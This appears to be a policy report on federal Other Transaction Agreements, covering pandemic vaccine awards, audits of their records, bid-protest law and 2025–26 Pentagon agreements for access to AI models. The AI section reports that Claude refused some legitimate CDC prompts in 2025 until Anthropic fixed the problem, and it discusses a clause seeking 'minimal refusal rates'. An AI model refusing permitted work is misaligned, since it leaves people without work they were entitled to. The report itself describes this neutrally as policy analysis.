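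Moderna's pandemic flu vaccine project shows how much exit terms can matter. In July 2024, BARDA awarded the company $176 million through its consortium, the Rapid Response Partnership Vehicle, to develop an mRNA vaccine. In January 2025 it added about $590 million, for a total of roughly $766 million. Both were project awards under the consortium's OTA. On May 28, 2025, Moderna announced that HHS had ended the award for late-stage development, along with the government's right to buy doses before a pandemic. The same day, the company reported encouraging results from an early trial.

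HHS went further on August 5, announcing that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It ended agreements with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, removed mRNA work from several other agreements, and rejected proposals it had not yet funded, including some submitted through the consortium. So only part of the $500 million was money the government had already promised under OTAs. HHS let some nearly finished projects continue, including work by Arcturus.

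The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said mRNA vaccines did not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Many scientists disagreed because the COVID-19 vaccines had greatly reduced severe illness and death. The cancellations followed a change of administration and policy, so a company could have met all its milestones and still lost its funding.

Standard procurement contracts also generally let the government end the work "for convenience," even if the company is not at fault, and pay for the work done so far. Moderna might therefore have lost its flu award under a procurement contract too. But the parties to an OTA can agree to make it harder to end the agreement, as Pfizer and the Army did in 2020.

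Such protection suits a purchase better than research. The government lost little flexibility by promising to buy Pfizer's vaccine, because it owed nothing unless the FDA authorized the vaccine. If it had promised as firmly to fund several years of Moderna's research, it might have had to keep paying after the vaccine failed. As a compromise, a contract could guarantee the money for each stage of research and let the government leave only between stages, unless it paid a set fee to leave sooner. The company could then hire staff and reserve factory space for that stage without risking the whole cost if a new administration changed its mind.

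## How much time the tools saved

The Army and HHS awarded the vaccine OTAs much faster than the government usually makes large awards. GAO measured the time from solicitation (the formal request for offers) to award for six of the seven vaccine OTAs. It ranged from 27 days to about eight months, with a median of 54 days. GAO left out the seventh, HHS's agreement with Janssen, because it dated from 2017.

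GAO compared these times with those for two groups of awards it had reviewed before the pandemic. Its *Defense Acquisitions* (2019) covered 11 prototype OTAs, and its *Defense Contracts* (2018) covered 129 procurement contracts for weapons and related work.

| Group | Size of awards | Fastest | Slowest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 vaccine OTAs, 2020 | $126 million to $2 billion | 27 days | About 8 months | 54 days |
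| 11 earlier prototype OTAs | Ten from $1.2 million to $21.8 million, and one base agreement with a $10 billion ceiling | 45 days | 370 days | Nearly 10 months |
| 129 weapons contracts, fiscal 2014–2016 | About $5 million to over $12 billion | Less than a month | More than 4 years | About 9 months |

The median vaccine award took about a fifth as long as the median earlier OTA or the median weapons contract. But the earlier OTAs were no faster than the weapons contracts, which suggests that leaving the FAR did not save months by itself.

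### Limits of the comparison

GAO did not choose either of the older groups at random, and it warned against generalizing from them. The six vaccine OTAs are a complete set but a very small one. Two of them, AstraZeneca's May agreement with HHS and its October agreement with the Army, came from the same March 2020 solicitation. The Army agreement was the one that took eight months to award, and AstraZeneca was already working under the HHS agreement while it waited.

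The earlier OTAs were also for very different things, including uncrewed ships, microchip testing and an AI war-gaming tool. The slowest took 370 days because the Army wanted several contractors to build a network of airborne sensors together. The Army first had to choose among a new consortium, an existing one, a procurement contract and separate OTAs. The fastest took 45 days because the Air Force official in charge already knew the company, and there was no competition.

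One of the 11 was a base agreement with a consortium, so the time the Army spent agreeing on general terms counts in that group. The Army had done the same work for the medical consortium in 2016, but that time isn't counted toward the vaccine awards.

GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) is a better baseline, because it covers about 235,000 defense contracts and orders from fiscal 2019 through 2022. The Army's stand-alone contracts worth $250 million or more took a median of 200 days. Against that baseline, the vaccine OTAs were still much faster, but by about five months instead of eight.

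Officials moved fast on what they considered urgent, vaccines above all, but the same data show that the emergency did not speed up large defense purchases in general. The median time for all contracts and orders above $250,000 fell from 41 days in fiscal 2019 to 32 in fiscal 2022. But for those worth $50 million or more, it rose from 185 days in fiscal 2019 to 223 in fiscal 2020 and 255 in fiscal 2022.

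A fair test of OTAs would compare them with procurement contracts of similar size, for similar products, in the same office. GAO's 2024 study covers only contracts and orders under the FAR, so it does not make this comparison.

### The other causes of speed

The Army saved time by adding four of its five vaccine projects to the medical consortium's existing OTA, and HHS did so by adding COVID-19 work to its 2017 agreement with Janssen. Existing contracts save time under the FAR too. Across the Defense Department, GAO found a median of 21 days for an order under an existing contract, compared with 97 days for a new stand-alone contract. Part of that gap comes from the Defense Logistics Agency, whose computers help place many routine orders in less than a day. In the Army, the gap was smaller, with medians of 49 and 70 days.

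The Army took a median of 178 days to set up a new umbrella contract, so having an agreement already in place mostly means doing the slow work earlier. An OTA's advantage is that it can cover a wider range of work. A senior HHS official told GAO that the department could not have redirected a procurement contract to COVID-19 as quickly as it redirected Janssen's OTA.

**Approvals and notice to Congress.** The department used the CARES Act changes for all five Army vaccine agreements. The Army's senior procurement executive, rather than an under secretary, approved them, and the department told the defense committees within a week after each award instead of 30 days before.

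Notifying Congress later saved at most about 30 days per award, and less if officials could have negotiated while they waited. It mattered for the fastest award, which took 27 days and would have broken the normal rule unless the department had notified Congress before asking for offers. The time saved by delegating approval is harder to estimate because it depends on how quickly an under secretary would have acted.

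The Army used undefinitized awards to let Sanofi, Novavax and AstraZeneca start before it had settled each agreement's total cost and parts of the work, including clinical trials. It finalized all three agreements in December 2020, two to five months after the awards. HHS had done the same with AstraZeneca in May, when it also left the government's rights to intellectual property unsettled.

GAO's count stops at the award, so it leaves out much of the negotiation for four of the six OTAs, whose final terms came later. The other two, Pfizer's agreement and the Army's agreement with Janssen, had final terms from the start. For AstraZeneca's agreement, the government asked for offers in March and settled the final terms in December, about nine months later, roughly the median for the weapons contracts. The early start was still valuable because the company could work in the meantime. If the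 Army had refused to let companies begin without final terms, both sides would have had more reason to negotiate quickly.

Agencies also make undefinitized awards outside OTAs. The three departments in GAO's audit obligated $4.7 billion on undefinitized procurement contracts during the first year of the pandemic.

Congress had provided emergency funds by the end of March 2020, so officials did not have to wait for a new budget. An OTA cannot replace an appropriation. According to GAO's summary of the Defense Department's 2018 guide, choosing an OTA neither increases nor restricts the money an agency may spend.

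HHS could not have handled all the awards alone. In March 2021, an outside company assessed the office of the department's senior procurement executive and found too few staff, limited money to hire more, weak oversight of contracts and outdated policies. The Army supplied staff as well as the broader legal authority. A better form of agreement would not have helped HHS much without people free to negotiate it.

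### Procurement contracts in the same emergency

Moderna is the closest comparison with Pfizer. A few weeks after Pfizer's OTA, the government ordered the same number of doses of Moderna's mRNA vaccine under a procurement contract. The FDA authorized the two vaccines a week apart. GAO did not measure award times for Moderna's contracts, so we can't compare how long the two negotiations took. But even under the FAR, Moderna was one of the first two companies to deliver.

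Pfizer's second order is a stronger counterexample, because the seller and the product stayed the same. In December 2020 the Defense Department began negotiating for another 200 million doses, worth $4 billion. Pfizer had not yet delivered the first 100 million, so it did not qualify for a production OTA without a new competition. The department used procurement contracts instead and signed the first one that month. This deal was easier than July's, since the vaccine now existed and both sides had a price to start from. Even so, waiting to qualify for a production OTA would have delayed the order.

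Other procurement contracts were faster still. In March 2020, the Army Corps of Engineers hired Turner Construction to build a temporary hospital on Long Island for an estimated $101 million. It awarded the contract about a week after requesting a proposal and settled the terms 22 days later. On the day its program office received the request, HHS gave the American Red Cross an undefinitized contract to collect plasma from recovered patients. The Department of Homeland Security moved about as fast with an OTA, arranging $23 million of airport health screening within a day. The contractor began on a verbal agreement and signed the written one 24 days later.

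Large procurement contracts could be quick before the pandemic too. Two of the 129 weapons contracts took no more than 20 days, less time than any of the vaccine OTAs, and one of them was worth about $280 million. When GAO surveyed contracting officials about a smaller group of these contracts, they most often attributed the time saved to the office making the award a priority and to the company responding quickly. Some also credited waivers of the usual rules, and all three are possible under the FAR.

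Officials who used OTAs in the pandemic told GAO that an OTA could take weeks, while a procurement contract would generally take months. But they were explaining a choice they had already made, and GAO did not test how long procurement contracts would have taken instead. Officials at the Defense Department and the Transportation Security Administration also said that OTAs are not always faster. The Defense Department's 2018 guide warned that an OTA can take longer because the two sides may have to draft and negotiate every term.

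Tom Temin of Federal News Network raised the same doubt with Marie Mak, who directed GAO's audit. He pointed out that the FAR already allows rapid buying and suggested that agencies might have neglected those provisions. Mak replied that OTAs suit new technology, such as a vaccine still in development, better than ordinary goods such as masks. She thought their flexibility had been very important in getting vaccines sooner.

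Mak's distinction fits the evidence fairly well. An OTA probably saves the most time when a broad agreement already exists and the work is new or likely to change. It may also save time when a company would reject standard terms, as Pfizer might have. For a finished product from a willing seller, the pandemic record gives little reason to expect an OTA to be faster.

### What has to be ready beforehand

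The most useful preparation is a base agreement that covers the likely work and has room under its ceiling. Officials need to negotiate it in ordinary times, when a delay of several months does little harm. They also need money they can commit at once and a clear idea of what to buy. When the Corps awarded the contract for the Long Island hospital, which never treated a patient, it had not decided the type, quantity or location of some equipment and structures. Adding items missing from the original contract raised the cost by $54 million.

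Approvals should be easier next time, because a senior procurement executive can now approve agreements as large as the Army's vaccine OTAs without emergency powers. Officials must still notify Congress 30 days in advance, so they would need to get a new exception or send the notice early.

Agencies also need a plan for settling terms after work has begun. For ordinary undefinitized contracts, the Defense Department must normally require final terms within 180 days of receiving an adequate proposal, or before it has committed more than half the estimated price, whichever comes first. The CARES Act let the department waive these limits during the pandemic. Officials could write similar limits into an OTA and insist on settling up front any terms that would be hard to win later, such as rights to use the results.

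Even with these limits, a contract's price can stay unsettled for a long time. In April 2020 the Air Force ordered jet engines from General Electric for four foreign governments, partly to support the company through the collapse in air travel. The Air Force had still not settled the price 349 days later because the company had not submitted an adequate proposal, so the 180-day limit had not started to run.

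Trained staff take the longest to build up. In a separate review of pandemic contracts, GAO found that officials had struggled with tight deadlines, unfamiliar products and suppliers new to federal work. By the end of May 2021, agencies had canceled $4 billion in obligations, sometimes because they had ended the contracts. HHS finished an emergency guide for its preparedness office in April 2023 and trained contracting officials to use it. In July 2024, HHS, the Defense Department and Homeland Security completed a joint report on what they had learned.

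The government-wide guide to emergency purchasing dates from January 2011. The White House budget office told GAO in August 2024 that it would replace the guide with a simpler version linking to current online resources, but gave no completion date. The office had given GAO no further information as of March 2025.

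## Tracking, auditing and challenging the awards

The agencies awarded the pandemic OTAs quickly but kept poor records of them. Congress and the public could track the spending only through the federal procurement database, and in 2021 GAO had to correct the database's entries before it could add up the agencies' commitments. Rival companies also have fewer ways to challenge an OTA than an ordinary contract. Auditors therefore did most of the checking, along with outsiders who pressed for the documents.

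### What the database got wrong

By mid-March 2021, the Defense Department, HHS and Homeland Security had recorded $10.9 billion in COVID-19 OTAs. GAO found at least $1.6 billion more. About $1.55 billion of that came from HHS's preparedness office, which had entered its OTAs in the part of the database meant for procurement contracts, so a search of the OTA records would have shown none from that office. The Defense Department had failed to label $52.5 million for Pfizer's vaccine as pandemic spending, and Homeland Security had made the same mistake with $25.5 million for health screening at airports and other ports of entry.

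These were labeling errors rather than missing money. The entries for ATI were more misleading, because they credited the firm with the $7.2 billion it had passed on, nearly all of it to five drug companies. The OTA records had a field for the organization that signed an agreement but none for the consortium member that did the work. ATI's staff also disliked this, because it made the firm appear to keep billions of dollars. ATI's websites could be more useful than the official records, because they gave some information about which members had won awards.

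The Defense Department's report to Congress for fiscal 2019 also did not name the consortium members that had received OTA money, though it indicated which OTAs had gone to consortia. Homeland Security's report named some members, but the department did not publish it. Without the names, outsiders could not check whether OTAs were attracting new suppliers, which is one of the main purposes of OTAs.

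### Supervising the management firm

GAO was also concerned that a management firm could sway government decisions. Federal policy reserves some decisions for government employees, such as whether a price is fair and reasonable. A contractor may do work that closely supports these decisions, including analyzing a company's costs, but the agency should then plan extra supervision and document that it has the staff to provide it. GAO reviewed six pandemic awards that went through ATI and found no such documentation in any of the files.

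Officials disagreed about whether they needed one. The Army officer responsible for the wearable devices accepted that ATI's work closely supported government decisions, but said he had monitored the firm to make sure everyone "stayed in their lanes." An official at Army Contracting Command, which had made the other five awards, told GAO that the policy did not appear to cover ATI's work. That is hard to reconcile with the command's training, which described negotiating and awarding project agreements as typical duties of a management firm and warned that the firm's services could come close to government functions.

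GAO described a risk but gave no example of ATI improperly influencing an award. Homeland Security's 2019 guide already included a simple remedy, which was for officials to review a management firm's tasks before and after an award. The HHS and Defense Department guides did not address the problem.

### What became of the 14 recommendations

GAO made 14 recommendations, and the agencies accepted 11. The Defense Department partly agreed with one more, and Homeland Security rejected the remaining two. The table sets out the dispute over these three.

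| Recommendation | The agency's objection | The auditors' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department: consider a consistent way to track OTAs used in national emergencies | The pandemic response was unique, and agencies are unlikely to use OTAs in future emergencies, so changing the database is not worth the cost | The three agencies' OTA spending had more than tripled in the two years before the pandemic, and OTAs will probably play a part in future emergencies |
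| Homeland Security: consider the same | The law requires it to report only research and prototype OTAs, and the database is for summary details rather than dollars | Its $57 million in COVID-19 OTAs included no research or prototype agreements, yet it reported them and mislabeled 45% of the money; the database is the official source for dollar amounts |
| Homeland Security: tell staff how to label COVID-19 OTAs | Its 2019 guide already covers labeling, and it keeps an internal log | The guide predates COVID-19, and the public cannot see the log |

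By July 2026, GAO had closed 12 of the 14 recommendations as implemented, including all three in the table. Homeland Security gave its staff labeling instructions in January 2022, though it had rejected that recommendation. The outcome on emergency tracking was much weaker. GAO had asked four agencies only to "consider" making it a priority. In February 2022, the board that controls changes to the database discussed the idea, and Defense Department officials said no board member saw a need for it. GAO counted the discussion as enough and closed all four recommendations.

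The Defense Department's prediction about future emergencies already looks doubtful. In June 2026, BARDA turned to its own OTA consortium for Ebola vaccines.

The recommendations on naming consortium members led to new fields in the database in June 2022, which show whether an OTA went to a consortium and which members are doing the work.

Both unfinished recommendations concern the influence of management firms. In its July 2023 guide, the Defense Department told officials not to let a firm make the government's decisions, but it did not cover work that closely supports those decisions. The department said in September 2025 that it would address this in a 2026 update. HHS said in March 2025 that it was still working on its guidance. By then, BARDA had been using ATI to manage its consortium for well over a year.

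### The inspector general's audit

The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) had found broader problems three months before GAO's report. Its *Audit of Other Transactions Awarded Through Consortiums* (2021) examined 13 base agreements active in fiscal 2018 and 2019. The database listed their value as $24.6 billion, while the agreement files contained 718 projects worth $8.7 billion.

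Much of the difference arose because officials had entered an agreement's ceiling as its value. For one agreement with no ceiling, they entered $999,999,999, although its projects totaled $41.6 million. They also entered a $2 billion agreement twice. The distortion was greatest for the Navy and Marine Corps, where three agreements listed at $1.1 billion had produced $95 million in projects. Many offices kept their own spreadsheets to make up for the database's flaws, but these had errors too. One listed a project worth about $37 million as $37,695.

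The auditors did not choose the 13 agreements at random, so the size of the error may not apply to all consortium awards. But the causes, including a database that could not separate individual projects, affected the whole department.

The auditors also criticized how officials made some of the awards. Marine Corps officials compared 11 consortia, then signed with the management firm they preferred without asking it for a proposal or a price. A Navy official defended this as a reasonable result of market research. The auditors replied that the same research had found enough qualified candidates for a competition.

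Officials also interpreted the approval rules differently. One Air Force office obtained approval for a base agreement's entire $1.41 billion ceiling. An Army office sought approval for only the first phase of a project, worth $7.3 million, although all three phases would cost about $226 million. The full amount would have required approval from the Army's senior procurement executive. The auditors blamed unclear guidance, but an office could also seek approval for only the first phase in order to avoid senior review.

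Security was another weakness. The department relied on management firms to vet consortium members and protect restricted information. It also tended to review each project's information separately, so officials could miss sensitive details that someone could learn only by combining several documents.

The Department of Defense agreed with 12 of the 13 recommendations in its OIG's *Audit Other Transactions Awarded Through Consortiums* and partly agreed with the other. The audit's online record listed four as still open in March 2026. Those four cover approval levels, training, vetting of consortium members and security reviews of combined information.

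### Why the department cannot tell whether OTAs work

In September 2025, GAO reported that the Defense Department had spent $62.9 billion on OTAs in four years but still could not assess how well they were delivering equipment to troops.

The main gap in tracking comes after the prototype stage, because the database reliably identifies follow-on production OTAs but not follow-on procurement contracts. Officials collect those contracts by hand for an annual report to Congress. They reported 48 for fiscal 2023, but GAO found that only seven were production contracts and most of the others were OTAs. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of that year's data request, and they restored it the next year. They had also discussed changing the database but decided it was not a priority.

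The new consortium fields helped. Of 2,431 records from fiscal 2023 and 2024, 2,036 correctly named the members doing the work, but the other 395 named the management firm. Some offices add each new project as a modification to the base agreement. The database copies the original award's details into every modification, so officials cannot enter the member's name.

The vaccine awards appear to have used this structure. In KEI's list of pandemic contracts, Janssen's August 2020 vaccine agreement is numbered as the 81st modification to ATI's base agreement. If the Army made these awards the same way today, the database could still show ATI instead of the drug companies.

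The department also cannot say how much OTA money reaches nontraditional contractors. About 94% of OTA money, or $59 billion, went to agreements in which at least one nontraditional contractor took part to a "significant extent," but a traditional contractor can still receive most of the money under such an agreement. At four consortia that GAO examined, nontraditional contractors led only about 50% to 60% of projects. Traditional companies such as Raytheon and Lockheed Martin led most of the 18 weapons programs in GAO's sample.

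Congress ordered the department to have a process in place by December 2025 for tracking awards to nontraditional contractors and small businesses. The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to track production contracts systematically and to report consortium members accurately. GAO still listed both as open in January 2026.

Better records would show how many prototypes reached production, but not whether using an OTA affected the outcome. For example, the Army canceled a long-range howitzer after finding that its new turret and gun tube could not withstand repeated firing. GAO attributed the failure mainly to immature technology, which could have caused the same problem under a procurement contract.

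### Getting the contracts released

The database gives few details of an agreement's terms, even when its entries are correct, so anyone who wanted to know what the government had promised the vaccine makers needed the agreement itself. Federal News Network described consortium OTAs as "something of a black box" for outside researchers and journalists.

KEI obtained most of its collection of pandemic contracts through Freedom of Information Act requests and lawsuits. It took others from HHS's online reading room and from company filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Reporters also used government releases. NPR could not analyze the terms of Pfizer's deal until about four months after the Army approved it.

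Those who kept seeking a contract could get a fuller copy. Moderna signed its development contract with HHS in April 2020, and on February 8, 2021, KEI obtained a less redacted copy through a lawsuit. For Novavax's vaccine agreement, one copy came from the company's securities filings, and HHS released the Army's July 2020 letter at the end of November. Through a lawsuit, KEI obtained the statement of work and the December letter that settled the terms.

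Parts of the contracts stayed secret, including Pfizer's main termination terms. Officials also removed the dates of a Regeneron modification and of several amendments to Janssen's vaccine agreement. There are good reasons to protect a manufacturing method, but it is harder to see how an amendment's date would help a competitor, and dates help the public work out how quickly officials acted.

OTAs explain only part of the secrecy. Moderna's April 2020 award was a procurement contract, and KEI still had to sue for a fuller copy. But an OTA through a consortium adds another layer of documents. The five-year exemption from disclosure for some OTA information has ended for anything companies submitted in 2020. A new request might therefore produce more, although the ordinary protection for trade secrets still applies.

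### Bid protests

A company that loses a competition for an ordinary federal contract can file a bid protest, a formal challenge to the agency's decision, with GAO or the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. Both options are more limited for OTAs.

GAO generally does not review OTA awards, but it will consider a timely complaint that the agency was not legally allowed to use an OTA. Oracle won on that ground in 2018, when GAO found that the Army had not met the conditions for giving REAN Cloud a follow-on production OTA. The Department of Defense OIG describes a failed protest over a base agreement initially worth $2 billion. The losing company first protested to the agency, arguing among other things that the Army should have used a procurement contract. The Army replied that its request for offers did not allow agency-level protests. The company then went to GAO, which dismissed the case, partly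 because the company had filed too late.

Litigants at the Court of Federal Claims dispute whether the court can hear challenges to OTAs. Under the Tucker Act, an "interested party" can object to a request for offers, an award or a violation of law "in connection with a procurement or a proposed procurement." The government argues that this excludes OTAs, since an OTA is by definition not a procurement contract. Several judges have rejected the argument, for different reasons.

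In *Hydraulics International*, a 2022 case, the Army had used a consortium manager to request ideas for upgrading the ground power units that serve its helicopters. According to PubKGroup, which summarizes contract rulings, the court decided it could hear the protest because the OTA was part of the Army's process for determining what it needed to buy. In another case PubKGroup describes, the court accepted a protest over follow-on production. It reasoned that the government acquires goods at that stage, whatever the agreement is called, whereas it may not own a prototype.

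The broadest ruling is the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Raytheon Company v. United States* (2025). Raytheon and Northrop Grumman were both designing a weapon to intercept hypersonic missiles under prototype OTAs. In September 2024, the Missile Defense Agency kept Northrop Grumman and dropped Raytheon, which sued, alleging that officials had used unannounced selection criteria. Judge Bonilla refused to dismiss the case but did not decide whether the agency had treated Raytheon unfairly. He called the court the "de facto forum" for protests over the Defense Department's OTAs, with possible limited exceptions. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes his emphasis on the "direct benefit" the government would receive in products or services.

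Less than four months later, Judge Hertling took a narrower view in *Telesto Group v. United States*. *Other Transaction Authority* (Williams and Levasseur, 2025) describes his approach as a "principal purpose" test, which depends on what the agreement is mainly for. Earlier rulings had suggested that the court could hear a protest at any stage if the agency had planned from the start to buy the product later. *Telesto* departs from those rulings (Bell, *The Telesto Decision*), but it does not bind other judges. According to *Measuring the Scope of COFC's Telesto Bid Protest Ruling*, agencies could use the decision to shield their OTAs from protest, for instance by keeping the prototype work clearly separate from any purchase.

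A losing company's chance of a hearing may therefore depend on which judge gets the case. Both judges asked for guidance from Congress or the Federal Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions they must follow.

Pfizer's 2020 agreement would probably have been open to protest under either test, because the Army was paying only for doses and wanted them for immediate use. A research agreement that produced only data would be much harder to challenge.

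A protester must also have a direct stake in the award. Law360's *The 5 Most Important Bid Protest Decisions of 2025* (2026) includes both *Telesto* and a case brought by the AI company Percipient.ai. In the Percipient.ai case, which did not involve an OTA, the full Federal Circuit ruled that only actual or prospective bidders whose own economic interests are at risk can sue. Taxpayers, journalists and nonprofits therefore cannot file a bid protest.

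### The Brook Jackson lawsuit

The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf when a company has obtained federal money by fraud. A whistleblower who sues can keep a share of anything the government recovers.

Brook Jackson had worked briefly for Ventavia, a contractor that helped run Pfizer's vaccine trial. In January 2021 she sued Ventavia, Pfizer and Icon, another company involved in the trial. According to Bowden's *Whistleblower Protections and Government Intervention*, she alleged that false data and violations of the trial's rules had led the FDA to authorize the vaccine and the government to pay billions of dollars for it.

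The terms of Pfizer's OTA made this hard to prove, because the government was paying for authorized doses, not for the trials. A violation at one of Ventavia's sites did not by itself make Pfizer's bills false. Jackson had to connect the violation to the FDA's decision, and that decision to the payments. If the government had been paying for the trial, a false trial report would have been much closer to a false claim for money.

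On March 31, 2023, Judge Truncale of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas granted all three companies' motions to dismiss *United States of America ex rel. Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*. The case continued, and the court later let the government intervene and end it. Jackson appealed that decision to the Fifth Circuit, which has heard oral argument. The appeal concerns the government's right to end the case, so the judges could rule for either side without deciding whether anyone falsified data.

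Whistleblowers may lose the right to bring private suits under the False Claims Act. A&O Shearman's *Fifth Circuit Judge Renews Scrutiny Of FCA's Qui Tam Constitutionality* reports that Judge James Ho of the Fifth Circuit has urged his court to reconsider a 2001 decision on these suits. Another federal judge has already held them unconstitutional, and the government appealed that ruling to the Eleventh Circuit. Steptoe's *False Claims Act Year in Review* suggested that the Supreme Court could take up the question as early as late 2026.

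### Checks an outsider can run

An outsider can learn a good deal about an OTA without suing anyone:

- Search the procurement database for both OTAs and contracts, since HHS recorded one as the other. The Defense Department reports research OTAs in a separate system for grants and other assistance, and NIH said in 2021 that it would use a grants database for its own.
- See who received the money. If the recipient is a management firm, check the fields for consortium members and then the consortium's website.
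- Compare the amount obligated with the ceiling. A very round figure, or one such as $999,999,999, is probably not actual spending.
- Request the base agreement, the project agreement, all modifications and, for a prototype OTA above $100 million, the written approval.
- Add up the phases and options of a project to see whether the total should have gone to a more senior official.
- For a follow-on production award, ask for evidence that the agency held a competition for the prototype and that the company completed it.
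- Look for the agreement in the company's securities filings. The company and the agency may have redacted different passages.
- Report suspected violations to the Defense Department's hotline. One complaint led to Department of Defense OIG's *Audit of DoD Hotline Allegations Concerning the DoD Ordnance Technology Consortium* (2022), which examined whether officials had followed the law and used enough competition.

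## Buying access to AI models

The Defense Department has been buying access to leading AI models through prototype OTAs since the summer of 2025. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the military's use of AI, signed one with OpenAI in June and one each with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. It dealt with the companies directly rather than through a consortium. The agreements committed little money at first. The department later demanded wider rights to use the models, and when Anthropic refused, it declared the company a security risk.

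### Ceilings of $200 million, commitments of $2 million

CDAO (2025) announced a ceiling of $200 million for each company, but the department initially committed about 1% of that. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists an obligation of $1,999,998 to OpenAI. *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the same amount for each of Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, the name used for xAI's award. The four obligations totaled just under $8 million, less than half of what the Army awarded for wearable devices in 2020.

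According to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, which republishes federal data on OpenAI's award, the government had still obligated about $2 million by the end of March 2026, and the agreement's potential value had risen by only one dollar. OpenAI may have earned more under other awards. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists a separate one-year OTA from October 2025, in which U.S. Cyber Command obligated $3.5 million for training on an AI platform.

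The inspector general found that the database overstated consortium awards. Its entry for OpenAI understates the award, giving a potential value of about $2 million and omitting the ceiling.

The official notices gave an estimated completion date of July 2026 for all four companies. But Anthropic said its agreement would last two years, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* gives an end date of July 14, 2027. OpenAI's agreement was originally due to end in June 2026, but the department extended it by a year.

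According to the records for OpenAI and Anthropic, the department held a competition using a published request for proposals, but the records don't include the number of companies that applied. Both awards qualified as prototype OTAs because a nontraditional contractor participated to a significant extent, and neither company reported sharing the cost. The recorded competition preserved the option of awarding follow-on production without competing it again.

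### What the companies agreed to provide

Most of what is known about the terms comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by the news organization The Intercept, working with the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. In September 2026 it published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The four companies agreed to provide:

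- access to their best language models, and prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting"
- briefings on how the models performed and where the technology was going, with feedback on the department's AI strategy
- training and "tabletop exercises," in which company engineers and policy experts work through simulated scenarios with officials
- forecasts of the risks that new models and features might bring

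The department could also give the companies test data for military uses and brief them on missions, threats and its plans for adopting AI. Google agreed to brief officials on how US adversaries use AI.

The best argument for using OTAs is that the department did not yet know which tasks the models would suit, and an ordinary software license would not have brought in the companies' engineers to help find out. An OTA also let the two sides add work as they learned. The companies' list of deliverables grew, although the government redacted the descriptions of the new ones.

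But it is much harder to tell whether the department got what it paid for than it was with Pfizer's vaccine. A company can give every briefing on schedule and still produce a tool that nobody uses. Access to a model also does not guarantee that it will be useful. One official said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that 20 minutes at home with Anthropic's model, Claude, could replace four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools, did not let that official connect a model to email or build agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, and a faster contract would not have removed those limits.

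The risk forecasts are also open to question. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest in reporting the risks of their own products, and argued for independent assessment. The companies know more than anyone else about their unreleased models, so their forecasts are useful, but an agency needs some way to check them.

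### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, usually for safety reasons. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, The Intercept reported that a contract document labeled P00003 expanded OpenAI's 2025 agreement and required the company to test and refine "mission models," defined as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates."

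An OpenAI spokesperson said that the department had proposed the wording in a draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the signed agreement did not contain it. A department spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI."

The Intercept had reasons to think the document was final. It had requested only signed contracts, and nothing marked the document as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, showed that OpenAI had accepted a version of P00003 that day. The Justice Department lawyer handling the case first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version.

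The government promised to supply the correct document but gave no date. The version signed on February 27 has the same heading, but all the text beneath it is redacted. So it is unclear from the evidence what OpenAI accepted on February 6. But according to both accounts, the department asked for the clause.

The request had a reasonable basis, because an agency that studies dangerous diseases needs a model that will discuss them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the word "minimal" doesn't limit which refusals should be removed. Khlaaf thought it probably meant few safeguards or none. A narrower clause could list the kinds of request the model must answer and the kinds it should still refuse.

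### How the department fell out with Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

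The department accepted these limits at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and then signed the July 2025 OTA.

In the fall of 2025, the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department now wanted permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

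On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. On February 24 he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept it by 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, he said, the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its usage restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

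Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defense. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes the designation as the first applied to an American company. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

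The OTA gave neither side much bargaining power. The department had obligated about $2 million on it and could have looked for another supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so. Anthropic told the court that the government's actions, by contrast, could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

Much of the military's use of Claude also came through other companies. Tillipman (2026) notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that Claude ran on classified networks through Maven, a system built by the software company Palantir. Anthropic's direct OTA therefore could not by itself determine how the military used Claude through Maven.

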